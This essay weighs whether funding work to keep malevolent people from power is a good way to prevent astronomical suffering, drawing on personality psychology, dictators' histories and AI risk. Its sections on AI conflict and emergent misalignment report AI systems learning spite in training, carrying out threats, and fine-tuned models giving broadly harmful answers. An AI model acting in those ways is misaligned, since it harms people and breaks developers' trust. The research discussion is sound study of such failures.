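# Arguments against prioritising malevolence reduction as a way to prevent astronomical suffering

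## What reducing malevolence means and why it was proposed

Reducing malevolence, as a cause for philanthropy and research, means keeping people with strongly sadistic, psychopathic or similarly dangerous traits away from great power, or making such people rarer. It appeals mostly to people who worry about the very long-term future, especially those who fear it will contain astronomical suffering. The objections to it matter most to someone choosing what to support, such as a funder who wants to prevent astronomical suffering and is deciding whether to give one million dollars to reducing malevolence or to something else with the same aim.

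DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sets out the premises that usually lead people to work on preventing astronomical suffering: that people alive now should try to influence the long-term future and can do so predictably, that reducing intense suffering is among the foremost moral duties, and that averting the worst outcomes does more good than improving typical ones. This funder already accepts these premises. Philosophers dispute all of them, but their dispute concerns every project for preventing astronomical suffering. The funder's narrower question is whether malevolent people are the right target.

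### The terms

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any that has existed on Earth. The concept owes much to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which objects to treating extinction and utopia as the only possible futures, because humanity might survive, spread through space and cause vast suffering there. DiGiovanni divides s-risks into those that are side effects of pursuing some other goal, those that an intelligent being causes on purpose, and those that arise in nature without anyone's involvement. Malevolent people are relevant mainly to the deliberate kind.

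An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a similar definition in 2002, which *Existential Risk* restates. Existential risks partly overlap with risks of astronomical suffering. A cruel regime that ruled the galaxy forever would be an existential catastrophe that also caused astronomical suffering. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe too, but it would not cause astronomical suffering.

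A risk factor is a condition that makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely without being a catastrophe itself, much as high blood pressure raises the risk of strokes and heart attacks. *Risks from malevolent actors*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, classifies malevolence as a risk factor. Its importance therefore equals the severity of the catastrophes it contributes to, multiplied by how much it raises their likelihood.

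Lock-in is a state in which certain values or rulers stay in control for a very long time or forever. The idea is important in arguments about the far future because nobody can trace the effects of a grant across thousands of years. DiGiovanni argues that nobody has to, provided that near-term events can push the world into one lasting state or another. Most writers on the subject think the most likely means of lock-in is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

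Malevolence is a strong tendency to place negative value, or no value, on the well-being of others. *What is malevolence?*, a survey of the psychology for readers concerned with the long-term future, uses nearly the same definition. The definition covers people who don't care whether others suffer as well as people who want them to suffer.

Psychologists have mostly studied such people through four traits known as the Dark Tetrad. Althaus and Baumann also build on these four in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), the essay that popularised the proposal. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others to get ahead, care little for morality and are obsessed with power or wealth. Narcissists have an inflated sense of self-importance, crave admiration and lack empathy. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, lack guilt and behave antisocially. Sadists take pleasure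 in inflicting suffering.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Moshagen and colleagues, whose 2018 work *What is malevolence?* summarises, attribute this overlap to a single underlying disposition, which they call the dark factor of personality, or D. Psychologists similarly posit a general factor of intelligence behind people's scores on different mental tests. Moshagen and colleagues describe D as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even when this harms others or is done in order to harm them, while holding beliefs that justify doing so. D does not fully capture any one of the traits. This is a limitation for s-risks because a vain and scheming politician could have the same D score as a torturer, though only the torturer wants suffering for its own sake.

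All these traits are matters of degree, and many people show mild forms of them, such as flattering a boss or enjoying a rival's small embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with at least some highly elevated traits, such as those who would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to consolidate power. The cutoff is fairly arbitrary, and estimates of how common such people are depend on it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, reported in *What is malevolence?*, pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults from Western countries and estimated the rate of psychopathy at about 4.5 per cent. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent when they counted only studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard instrument whose critics think it relies too heavily on criminal behaviour.

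Answers to single survey questions give far higher numbers. Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries filled in a 16-item questionnaire on D, and almost 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. But someone with a grudge against a former boss can agree with that as readily as someone with a lasting taste for cruelty, so the result doesn't show that one adult in six is a potential tyrant. The case for reducing malevolence depends on people who can reach high office being lastingly cruel, or at least lastingly indifferent to suffering.

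### The case for the work

Althaus and Baumann start by observing that malevolent people often reach high office. Besides Hitler, Stalin and Mao, they list Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Kim Il-sung, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot, among others. Their explanation is that Machiavellian and narcissistic people want power more than most, and that where politics is violent and lawless, anyone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. Some dark traits hold people back, since impulsive offenders tend to end up in prison. Althaus and Baumann therefore worry most about people who are cruel, grandiose and manipulative but control their impulses well.

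Data from ordinary democracies and businesses loosely fit this picture. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9 per cent in samples of managers, executives and certain other professionals, nearly three times their figure for the general population. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a short questionnaire on D to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. But students are an odd comparison group for politicians, and both results rely on self-reports. A longitudinal study of 1,526 people, which *What is malevolence?* also cites, found only a weak link between narcissism and having a supervisory job. Dark traits seem likely to be modestly more common among the powerful, but the frightening examples come from dictatorships, revolutions and failing democracies, where no such surveys were done.

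Althaus and Baumann note that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were at the centre of the Second World War, the Holocaust, the Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and that their cruelty was personal as well as political. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. Hitler ordered the filming of the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann admit that a correlation between a ruler's character and the deaths under his rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians who know how many people a ruler killed will look for signs of malevolence in him, and may miss the same signs in a ruler who did good. They also grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities, but claim that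 personality made a substantial difference as well, at least in autocracies.

According to the argument, malevolent leaders could also harm the long-term future in two ways. The first is gradual: they would make extremism, great-power war, arms races, corruption and distrust of institutions more common, which would make every large catastrophe harder to avoid. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for these links fairly weak and say they are only somewhat confident in them.

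The other route is through advanced technology. The reckless head of an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system that nobody can control. A leader who likes making threats and dislikes compromise might let a conflict escalate, and AI systems might inherit those habits from him. A sadist with sufficiently advanced technology could cause suffering on a scale no past torturer could have attempted. In the worst scenario, a dictator has both AI that does what he wants and mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. He would not have to die, and he could take control of the Earth and eventually much more, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty.

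This last scenario matters most to a funder concerned with s-risks. Stalin's crimes were vast, but they took place on one planet and within one lifetime. Going from there to astronomical suffering would require inventions that nobody has made, such as mind uploading. Althaus and Baumann accept that specific scenarios are speculative, but reply that keeping malevolent people from power is good according to almost every moral view, so a funder who turned out to be wrong about s-risks would still have done something worthwhile.

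A separate argument is that malevolent rulers, unlike altruistic or careless people, would try to lock in their values. If powerful AI comes to settle the future and altruistic people control it, they will probably leave room for later generations to change course, since they know that they might be mistaken. If careless people build it, some arbitrary goal may prevail, but nobody will have tried to make that goal permanent. The ambition to make one's values permanent has precedents. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and put up monuments whose names promised that they would last for ever, and some Germans called Hitler's state the Thousand-Year Reich.

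Both projects failed. Egyptians went back to their old gods after Akhenaten's death, and the Reich lasted twelve years. But neither ruler had machinery that could keep enforcing his will without him. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that AI-enforced institutions are fairly likely to arise within the lifetimes of people alive today.

The argument is still weaker than it first appears. People who care only about themselves have little reason to mind what happens after they die, unless they expect to live forever. Goals that nobody chose carefully might also last, because, as DiGiovanni points out, a sufficiently capable AI would have strong reasons to keep its goals from changing, whatever they were. People who are not malevolent can want permanence too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the possibility that the worst futures will come from fanatics in command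 of obedient AI, and fanatics need not be cruel by temperament. The argument supports only the more modest claim that a malevolent ruler who gained control of transformative AI would be more likely than most people to try to make that control permanent.

### What the money could buy

Althaus and Baumann propose several kinds of work, which have little in common beyond their purpose.

- Better measures of malevolence. Present tests are mostly questionnaires and interviews, which a clever liar can pass, so researchers would look for manipulation-proof measures, tests that the person tested cannot easily fake, perhaps with the help of former colleagues or brain imaging.
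- Screening for high posts. Candidates for head of government or chief executive would take such tests, much as applicants for a top-secret clearance already accept interviews with their former spouses and neighbours.
- Political reform. Stable democracies, less polarised politics and more women in leadership (dark traits are commoner among men) might all make it harder for malevolent people to rise.
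- Screening of influential minds. If scientists learn to emulate whole brains on computers, they would check the first people they copy for malevolence, and AI developers would do the same with the people whose feedback shapes their systems.
- Genetic selection. If parents come to choose among embryos anyway, they could avoid those with extreme polygenic scores for dark traits, a polygenic score being a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.

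Later writers have added more conventional measures. *What is malevolence?* suggests stricter background checks, support for whistleblowers, and investigative journalism about people about to become very powerful. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours controls on the computing power needed for advanced AI, better information security, and work to prevent coups carried out with AI. A grant "for reducing malevolence" could therefore pay a reporter's salary for some years or buy a single MRI brain scanner, which Althaus and Baumann estimate costs between $0.3 million and $3 million. A decisive objection to buying the scanner may not apply to paying the reporter.

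Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that manipulation-proof tests for malevolence may be very hard to develop. They think genetic selection on personality is probably difficult, because the effects of the relevant genes do not simply add up, and that it is open to such serious misuse that public advocacy for it would be premature. They suspect that many of the best political remedies, such as democracy and the separation of powers, are already in place. They also say that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination. On balance, they still recommend a mix of interventions and more research. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, rates the problem only "sometimes recommended" in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than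 on its top priorities.

### The questions for the funder

Whether to give the million dollars depends on several factors, which mostly multiply together. If malevolent people would cause only a tiny share of future suffering, or if nobody can identify them, the grant would do little good even if the other factors are favourable.

1. How much astronomical suffering would come from malevolent people, when careless people, ordinary institutions and AI systems could cause it as well?
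2. Would keeping a malevolent person from power change the outcome, or would a rival or the surrounding system produce much the same result?
3. Can anyone identify malevolent people accurately enough to screen them out?
4. Would selecting embryos or emulated minds work, and would it work before transformative AI arrives?
5. What harm could the work do, for instance in the hands of a government that brands its opponents psychopaths?
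6. What would the money add to the efforts of others, and what could the same money and people achieve elsewhere?
7. How should the funder combine uncertain answers to all of these in one decision?

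## How much astronomical suffering would come from malevolent people

Careless people, well-meaning people and AI systems could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without anyone being cruel. If they account for most of the expected suffering, keeping sadists and psychopaths out of power would prevent less than half of it.

"Expected" here means that each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of some amount of suffering counts as much as a one-in-ten chance of a hundredth of that amount. Malevolent people could therefore be an important cause of expected suffering even if they are an unlikely cause, as long as they would do far worse things than everyone else.

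### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the clearest case today of mass suffering that hardly anyone involved wants. By DiGiovanni's figures, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion a year. He thinks the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Shoppers want cheap meat, and farmers crowd animals into sheds to cut costs. Similarly, slaveholders mostly wanted labour and gave little moral weight to the people they enslaved.

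A civilisation spread across many star systems could repeat this with far more victims. It might run its economy on digital minds that suffer as they work. People who value untouched nature might seed other planets with wildlife, which would suffer from predation and disease as wild animals do on Earth. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life to predict what other civilisations are like. A more detailed simulation gives better forecasts but is more likely to contain creatures that can feel pain. Sparing them would take extra effort and make the simulation less accurate.

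How much digital minds would suffer depends partly on whether they can suffer at all, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how hard it is to build useful minds that don't. If such minds are easy to build, even mild concern for suffering would prevent most of it, but if they are hard to build, an indifferent civilisation probably wouldn't bother. It is somewhat reassuring that people have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings over time, and that cultivated meat may one day end the demand for slaughter. But the number of animals killed for meat rose several-fold in the same half-century that concern for animals grew.

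Indifference arguably counts as malevolence under the broad definition, and *What is malevolence?* accepts that almost everybody is malevolent to some degree in that sense. Malevolence would then be a cause of factory farming, but this doesn't help the funder, because the proposals, such as background checks on presidents, concern people with strongly elevated traits. Factory farming did not need such people, and background checks would not change what voters eat.

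### Conflict between AI systems

Suppose two powerful AI systems have incompatible goals. Both would usually do better by compromising than by fighting, but either might try to get more by threatening something the other values. If one was built to care about suffering, the other could gain by threatening to create it. If the threat failed and was carried out, it could cause suffering on a huge scale, even though neither system valued suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni compares this to war between states, which also leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. States fight anyway, for instance because each misjudges the other's strength or doubts that the other would keep an agreement.

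Conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite or unforgivingness, would make such outcomes more likely because they make an agent more willing to fight or carry out threats. AI systems could acquire these preferences in training without developers intending it. Developers might, for example, have many systems bargain with one another and reinforce whichever behaviour earns the most. A system that always punishes cheats, even when this leaves it worse off, will get better offers once the others have learned to expect punishment. Training then strengthens the vindictive behaviour, which looks harmless because the system rarely has to act on it. After deployment, the system may meet another with the same disposition, and neither will back down.

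DiGiovanni points out that human vengefulness may have evolved in much the same way, and cites game-theoretic models in which selection favours a preference for harming others. AI systems might also pick up vengeful habits by imitating human writing, and he gives the Bing chatbot as an example. The models show that selection can favour spite under certain conditions, but not how often the training of real systems meets those conditions or whether developers would notice and correct the result.

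### Near misses

A near miss is an AI that is aligned almost correctly but has a small error that causes great suffering. Brian Tomasik discusses the idea on his website Reducing Suffering. He observes that most goals an AI could have are unrelated to what humans care about. The standard hypothetical example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might cause suffering along the way, but suffering would not be its goal. Teaching an AI to care about happiness and pain brings its goals much closer to ours, but a mistake in doing so could lead it to produce pain instead of happiness.

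Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, is deliberately simple. Developers give an AI a function V that scores every possible future by how good humans would find it, and tell the AI to maximise V. An error then puts a minus sign in front of V, so the AI minimises V instead and looks for the worst future by human standards. The more accurately V describes what humans care about, the worse that future will be.

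Engineers could guard against this mistake with error-correcting memory, or by having independent teams specify the goal. But DiGiovanni reports that a low-stakes version has already happened. OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as many of them as possible.

In Tomasik's second example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI slightly misunderstands happiness and builds minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. He considers this somewhat more realistic than SignFlip. It would also be much less bad, because nothing would be trying to maximise the suffering.

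Tomasik uses a short calculation to explain why he takes even very unlikely sign errors seriously. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create in the reachable universe, and suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of it. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could prevent at most M/1,000,000. If the concern has a probability p of being reversed, the expected harm is about p × M, which exceeds the benefit whenever p is more than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and chose the millionth only for illustration. He has no settled view on whether the risk of near misses makes concern for suffering harmful overall, and he suspects that this concern does considerable good among people who can research such questions.

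He is also unsure what the argument implies for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend. Near misses would hardly ever happen without such research, because nobody would be aiming AI at human values, and they would not happen if the research were perfect. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether the world has passed that point. It is also not obvious that near misses are worse than other failures. A nearly aligned AI might still refuse to run simulations of torture that would be useful to a paperclip maximiser, or it might misunderstand what sentience is and create fewer beings who can suffer.

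Near misses weaken the case for targeting malevolent people because a laboratory staffed entirely by kind people could cause one. Its staff would be more likely than most to try to give an AI a concern for suffering, and that attempt makes a near miss possible.

### Cruel behaviour that appears by accident

AI models can also start behaving badly in ways that nobody trained them to. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, can make it behave badly in general even if the examples cover only one narrow subject. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

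Fine-tuning can make a model much less aligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction they had linked with honesty in the original model. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another. Much of what the original model had learned about honesty therefore seems to have survived the fine-tuning.

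For s-risks, it matters whether such a model has acquired a lasting preference for harm, and the later experiments give little reason to think it has. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful material, including bad medical advice, then tested how harmful the resulting models' outputs were and asked the models to assess themselves. Some of the models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives every model the same villainous character.

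Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour also varies from question to question, and that they could partly predict a model's score on a question from the activity the question produced inside the model before the fine-tuning. This suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on what was already in the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves open whether the fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character that the model can play or damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes testing this by repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering as before when it plays other characters.

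*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is the most sceptical. Differences in the length of the answers in the training data largely explained its early, apparent finding that a handful of good examples could realign a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of a stable change inside the models.

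To fill a galaxy with suffering, an AI would need a preference that survived later training and guided its plans for a very long time. Changes that researchers can reverse with a new batch of examples are weak evidence of such a preference, and bad financial advice is very different from sadism. Still, the experiments show that developers who aren't malevolent can produce broadly harmful behaviour through narrow training, and that developers don't yet understand well when this will happen.

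### How likely a malevolent person is to control transformative AI

The worst scenarios about dictators can begin only if a malevolent person gains control of transformative AI, or at least a strong influence over it. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists ways this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The person might run a laboratory that builds AGI, either through ordinary competition or with research stolen from a rival, and the system would then have to avoid being overpowered by another AI at the start. The person might also be a key employee at the leading laboratory, a politician with power over it, or an outsider who breaks into its systems.

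Buhler adds a less direct possibility, in which someone tries to build unpleasant but limited aims into an AI and the AI turns them into something much worse. This might happen through a technical error or an attempt to work out what the person would want on reflection. The list of possibilities is long, which makes the overall danger more likely, but most of them require several things to happen together, and Buhler doesn't estimate the probability of any of them.

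The best data cover only one part of the problem, how common dark traits are among people who might reach such positions. For narcissism, as for psychopathy, the estimates depend heavily on the definition. *What is malevolence?* describes a survey of 43,093 American adults that put narcissistic personality disorder at 6.2 per cent when at least one symptom had to cause trouble at work or in social life. A stricter analysis of the same data, which required every symptom to cause distress or impairment, gave 1.0 per cent. The stricter rule leaves out narcissists who are untroubled by their narcissism, who are probably better placed than the others to reach high office and stay there.

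Estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy also rest on few studies and vary widely. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, found only 15 studies to pool for the estimate of 4.5 per cent given earlier. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* notes that individual publications have reported rates of 6, 12 and 21 per cent in some groups.

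These rates are a much better guide to how often callous people will be near power than to how often someone will use that power for torture. Suppose that ten people will jointly decide how the first transformative AI is used, and that each has an independent 4.5 per cent chance of being a psychopath. The chance that at least one of them is a psychopath is then 37 per cent, or 75 per cent at the 12.9 per cent rate that Sanz-García and colleagues found among managers and certain other professionals. But a psychopath on a committee of ten may be unable to get his way, and most people who meet the criteria for psychopathy have no wish to create suffering on an astronomical scale.

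It is also doubtful that psychopaths rise to the top much more often than other people. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 studies, found only a weak relationship between psychopathy and leadership (Iowa State University, 2018). People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link appeared in men and was largely absent in women. The abstract concludes that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations "may be overblown" (reprinted in Medical Brief). Narcissism seems to follow a similar pattern. Another meta-analysis, by Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are neither better nor worse at leading.

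Landay and Harms, two of the researchers behind the psychopathy result, also drew a more worrying lesson from it. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they argued that the people who choose leaders are failing entirely to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. This is compatible with a weak correlation, because if psychopathy hardly affects who becomes a leader, psychopaths will be about as common among leaders as among everybody else. *What is malevolence?* argues that even this would create a nontrivial risk once leaders control transformative AI.

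Besides the desire for power that comes with dark traits, the essay gives another reason to expect somewhat higher rates of malevolence among powerful people. In one study, subordinates rated corporate psychopaths badly, but some of the psychopaths' superiors thought highly of them. However, pronounced psychopathy also makes people more likely to end up in prison, in psychiatric care or homeless.

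These figures come mostly from Western democracies, and *What is malevolence?* warns that a system such as North Korea's may favour malevolent people so strongly that their share of the population barely matters. The findings of Landay and colleagues are somewhat reassuring if an elected government or an ordinary company board will control transformative AI, but if a dictator or a faction that has seized power will control it, the only evidence comes from historical examples.

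### Why malevolent people might still matter most

The best reply to these arguments is that deliberate cruelty could produce far more suffering than indifference does. A factory farmer has no reason to make a chicken's life worse than cheap production requires, and would gladly buy a breed that felt no pain if it cost the same. A sadist would want the pain and look for ways to increase it. Comparing his two examples, Tomasik judges that a universe of badly designed minds would contain vastly less suffering for its size than one in which an AI was trying to create as much suffering as possible. A sadistic ruler with a fully obedient AI could bring about something close to the second case.

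It is less clear whether he would want to. Sadists enjoy causing suffering or seeing it, and no one could watch more than a tiny part of what happened across a galaxy. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question how much powerful sadists would care about suffering they could not observe. If they would care very little, a sadistic dictator might keep a torture chamber the size of a city and leave the rest of the universe alone. That would be horrific, but it would involve far less suffering than the scenarios that make people worry about s-risks. A ruler who hated an entire population might go further, because he could want its members to suffer whether or not he was watching.

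Hatred of that kind doesn't require a malevolent personality either. DiGiovanni notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and that a dictator might punish rule-breakers on an enormous scale. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2021 German survey in which about 12 per cent of respondents agreed that they take revenge for a serious wrong. Tomasik points to the long-standing belief among many Christians and Muslims that God justly torments sinners for ever. People convinced that they are just could therefore cause some of the most intense suffering in the future, and a test for sadism would not identify them.

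Malevolent people would also add to some of the other dangers. Besides passing his own habits on to an AI system, a spiteful leader might see no reason to remove spite that had developed in it by accident. Buhler thinks that the ways in which someone could give an AI conflict-seeking preferences are basically the same as those in which someone could give it catastrophic goals. This means that the causes overlap. If a catastrophe needed both a vindictive ruler and an AI that had learned vindictiveness in training, removing either would have prevented it, and it would be misleading to assign the suffering to only one of them. (How often a different ruler would have prevented a catastrophe is the subject of the next section.)

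A third reply is that technical difficulty may protect humanity less than one might hope from a malevolent person who tries to build an AI in his own image. Many writers on AI consider value fragile, meaning that a future has to get many things right at once to be very good. Leaving out freedom, friendship or contact with reality might be enough to spoil it. DiGiovanni observes that a massive increase in suffering is a simpler condition to meet. An AI with a slightly wrong version of a sadist's goals could therefore still fill the world with pain, even though a similar error might remove most of what was good about a kind person's goals.

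This reply is plausible but incomplete, because errors can spoil a cruel plan too. An AI that learned its goal from a sadist's reactions might find that he responds to screams and contorted faces, and produce endless convincing recordings of them without anyone suffering. Tomasik's suggestion that a nearly aligned AI might misunderstand sentience applies equally to an AI with cruel goals. And if great suffering is easy to cause by mistake, the danger is greater from well-meaning developers as well as from sadists.

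### Estimating the share

There appears to be no published estimate of how much expected astronomical suffering malevolent people would cause. DiGiovanni describes the causes of astronomical suffering but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. *What is malevolence?* concludes that malevolence is common enough among people likely to gain power to be concerning, which is a much weaker claim than that malevolence is the main cause of astronomical suffering. People who rank these dangers rely on their own judgement of how likely each is and how bad it would be.

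That judgement depends on the relative likelihood and severity of catastrophes with and without a malevolent person. If those without one are r times as likely, and those with one involve k times as much suffering, malevolent people account for k/(k + r) of the expected total. With r set at 20, a number invented for this example, their share is about 5 per cent if the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad (k = 1), half if k is 20, and 98 per cent if k is 1,000. Someone who believes that deliberately inflicted suffering is vastly more intense can therefore accept that malevolent control is unlikely and still think it the most important thing to prevent.

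But if k is very large, factory farming and careless simulations would matter little, and almost all expected suffering would come from cases in which something creates suffering on purpose. Malevolent people should then be compared with the other such cases, which include sign errors, threats that AI systems carry out and punishments by people who think them just. If malevolent control were three times as likely as all of these together, and equally bad, malevolent people would account for three quarters of the total, and if it were a third as likely, one quarter. There are no good estimates of any of these probabilities, so a funder can reasonably believe either.

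## Whether keeping malevolent people from power would change outcomes

When a malevolent candidate loses an election or fails a background check, somebody else takes the job. Keeping the malevolent candidate out therefore reduces harm only by the difference between the harm they would have done and the harm their replacement does. That difference will be small if a country's institutions, ideology or rewards for cruelty would push almost anyone towards atrocity, or if power would make the replacement cruel.

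The effect of keeping a malevolent person from power also depends on who takes their place. Suppose an ordinary person would have caused 60 per cent less harm than a tyrant, but there is an even chance that the next in line is just as malevolent as the tyrant. Keeping the tyrant out would then prevent 30 per cent of the harm on average. The chance of a malevolent replacement is probably highest where the worst tyrants arise, because violent politics removes scrupulous contenders early. If the Bolsheviks had passed over Stalin in the 1920s, they might have chosen Trotsky, who had defended terror in print, or Bukharin, who came to oppose forcing peasants onto collective farms. Far fewer people could plausibly have died under Bukharin, but it is less clear that this would have been true under Trotsky.

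### Institutions and instability

The Communists and Nazis together won 13 per cent of the German vote in 1928 and 56 per cent by 1933, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Hitler's personality is unlikely to have changed much in those five years, but Germany had been through an economic collapse. If instability was the main cause of what followed, Germany was likely to get a violent government even if Hitler had been kept out, because another extremist could have taken his place.

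Instability better explains how someone like Hitler could win power than what he did once he had it. An ordinary nationalist strongman might have jailed his opponents and rearmed Germany without trying to kill every Jew in Europe.

Korea is a better case for the importance of institutions. Since the country split in the mid-twentieth century, the South has become more than 20 times as wealthy as the North, where the state runs political prison camps that use forced labour, torture and summary executions. An ordinary person who took over the North's government would inherit the camps and a ruling class afraid of the consequences of closing them. The new leader might free some prisoners, or might lose power for trying.

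*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* replies that institutions have causes too, and that Kim Il-sung and his ideology, Juche, played a crucial part in creating North Korea's. If so, a leader's character matters most when the leader is founding a regime. Keeping a malevolent person from founding one could spare several generations from living under it, even if blocking a malevolent successor might change little.

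### Incentives that reward cruelty

King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo for profit, and his forces cut off workers' hands as a punishment. Greed seems to have been his main motive, and an ordinary owner would have faced the same temptation. Whether that owner would have given in depends on how much he valued strangers' lives relative to money, which is partly a matter of character. But the history of slavery suggests that many people with no unusual taste for cruelty give in when the profits are large enough.

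Incentives can also lead to wars that neither side wants. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they could not trust him to stop there, and the Soviet Union invaded. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes, treats this as a possible example of a commitment problem, in which two sides fight because one cannot credibly promise not to exploit a concession later. Another Soviet ruler would also have wanted to protect Leningrad, but might have reached a deal more easily if he had not been taking over the Baltic states at the same time.

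A regime's rewards for cruelty shape the behaviour of thousands of officials. Some members of the Nazi party may have begun with only moderate antisemitism and adopted more extreme views because these helped their careers and dissent could be fatal. Replacing one such official with another ordinary person would achieve little, but replacing the ruler could achieve much more because he has a large say in how officials are rewarded for cruelty.

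### What power does to people

A ruler may also become cruel after taking office. Althaus and Baumann grant that power tends to corrupt, so one could expect most people who reach the top of an autocracy to become more malevolent. Even a perfect screening test would then fail, because an ordinary candidate would pass it and become malevolent later. A funder would do better to support term limits and other safeguards that restrain any ruler.

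*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015), which Althaus and Baumann cite on this point, links corruption to how much power leaders have and to their testosterone levels, which vary from person to person. If both matter, the same power affects people differently, so it still makes a difference who holds it. This fits the usual view among psychologists that behaviour depends on both the situation and the person.

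Research on corruption can't show how an absolute ruler comes to order mass killings, because abusing an office for gain is a much smaller wrong than murder and experimenters can't give volunteers a dictator's power for decades. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 1963, come closer to atrocity. Many ordinary volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. But these results help explain why people carry out a dictator's orders much more than why he gives them.

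History also suggests that rulers differ greatly from one another, even if power makes most of them worse. Hitler set out his racial theories and his support for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before he took office, and Lenin advocated "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Juan Carlos I of Spain, by contrast, inherited a dictator's powers and helped turn the country into a democracy.

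### Judging rulers in hindsight

The belief that character matters rests mostly on stories about dictators, which are open to the hindsight bias that Althaus and Baumann admit.

Biographies can link malevolence to mass death even when personality made no difference. Suppose two rulers are equally vain, ruthless and short-tempered, and a civil war that neither could have prevented kills a million people in one of their countries. Biographers will search the childhood of the ruler whose country had the war for signs of cruelty, and may call the other ruler strong-willed. Anyone who compares the biographies will then find more deaths under the ruler described as malevolent.

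The bias may also affect examples of good rulers, who may seem more benevolent partly because of their policies. Althaus and Baumann name Juan Carlos, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as people who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems, enacted relatively beneficial policies and seemed more benevolent than Hitler, Mao or Stalin.

Asking experts doesn't remove the difficulty. Nai and Toros (2020) found that experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies significantly higher on dark traits than the average politician. Althaus and Baumann cite this result but warn that the experts may be biased. The public can err in the other direction. In Russian polls, approval of Stalin's historical legacy rose from 28 per cent in 2012 to 63 per cent in 2023, though Russians are unlikely to have learned anything favourable about him in that time.

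Records of what a ruler did in person are more reliable, and Stalin's instructions for torture would be evidence of cruelty whatever the death toll. But historians have presumably looked harder for such records on mass murderers than on obscure rulers, and nobody knows how many equally cruel rulers did little damage. A fair test would use personality ratings made before each ruler took power, when nobody could know the outcome. Althaus and Baumann agree that a more rigorous analysis would be valuable but say it would be difficult.

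### Whether leaders matter at all

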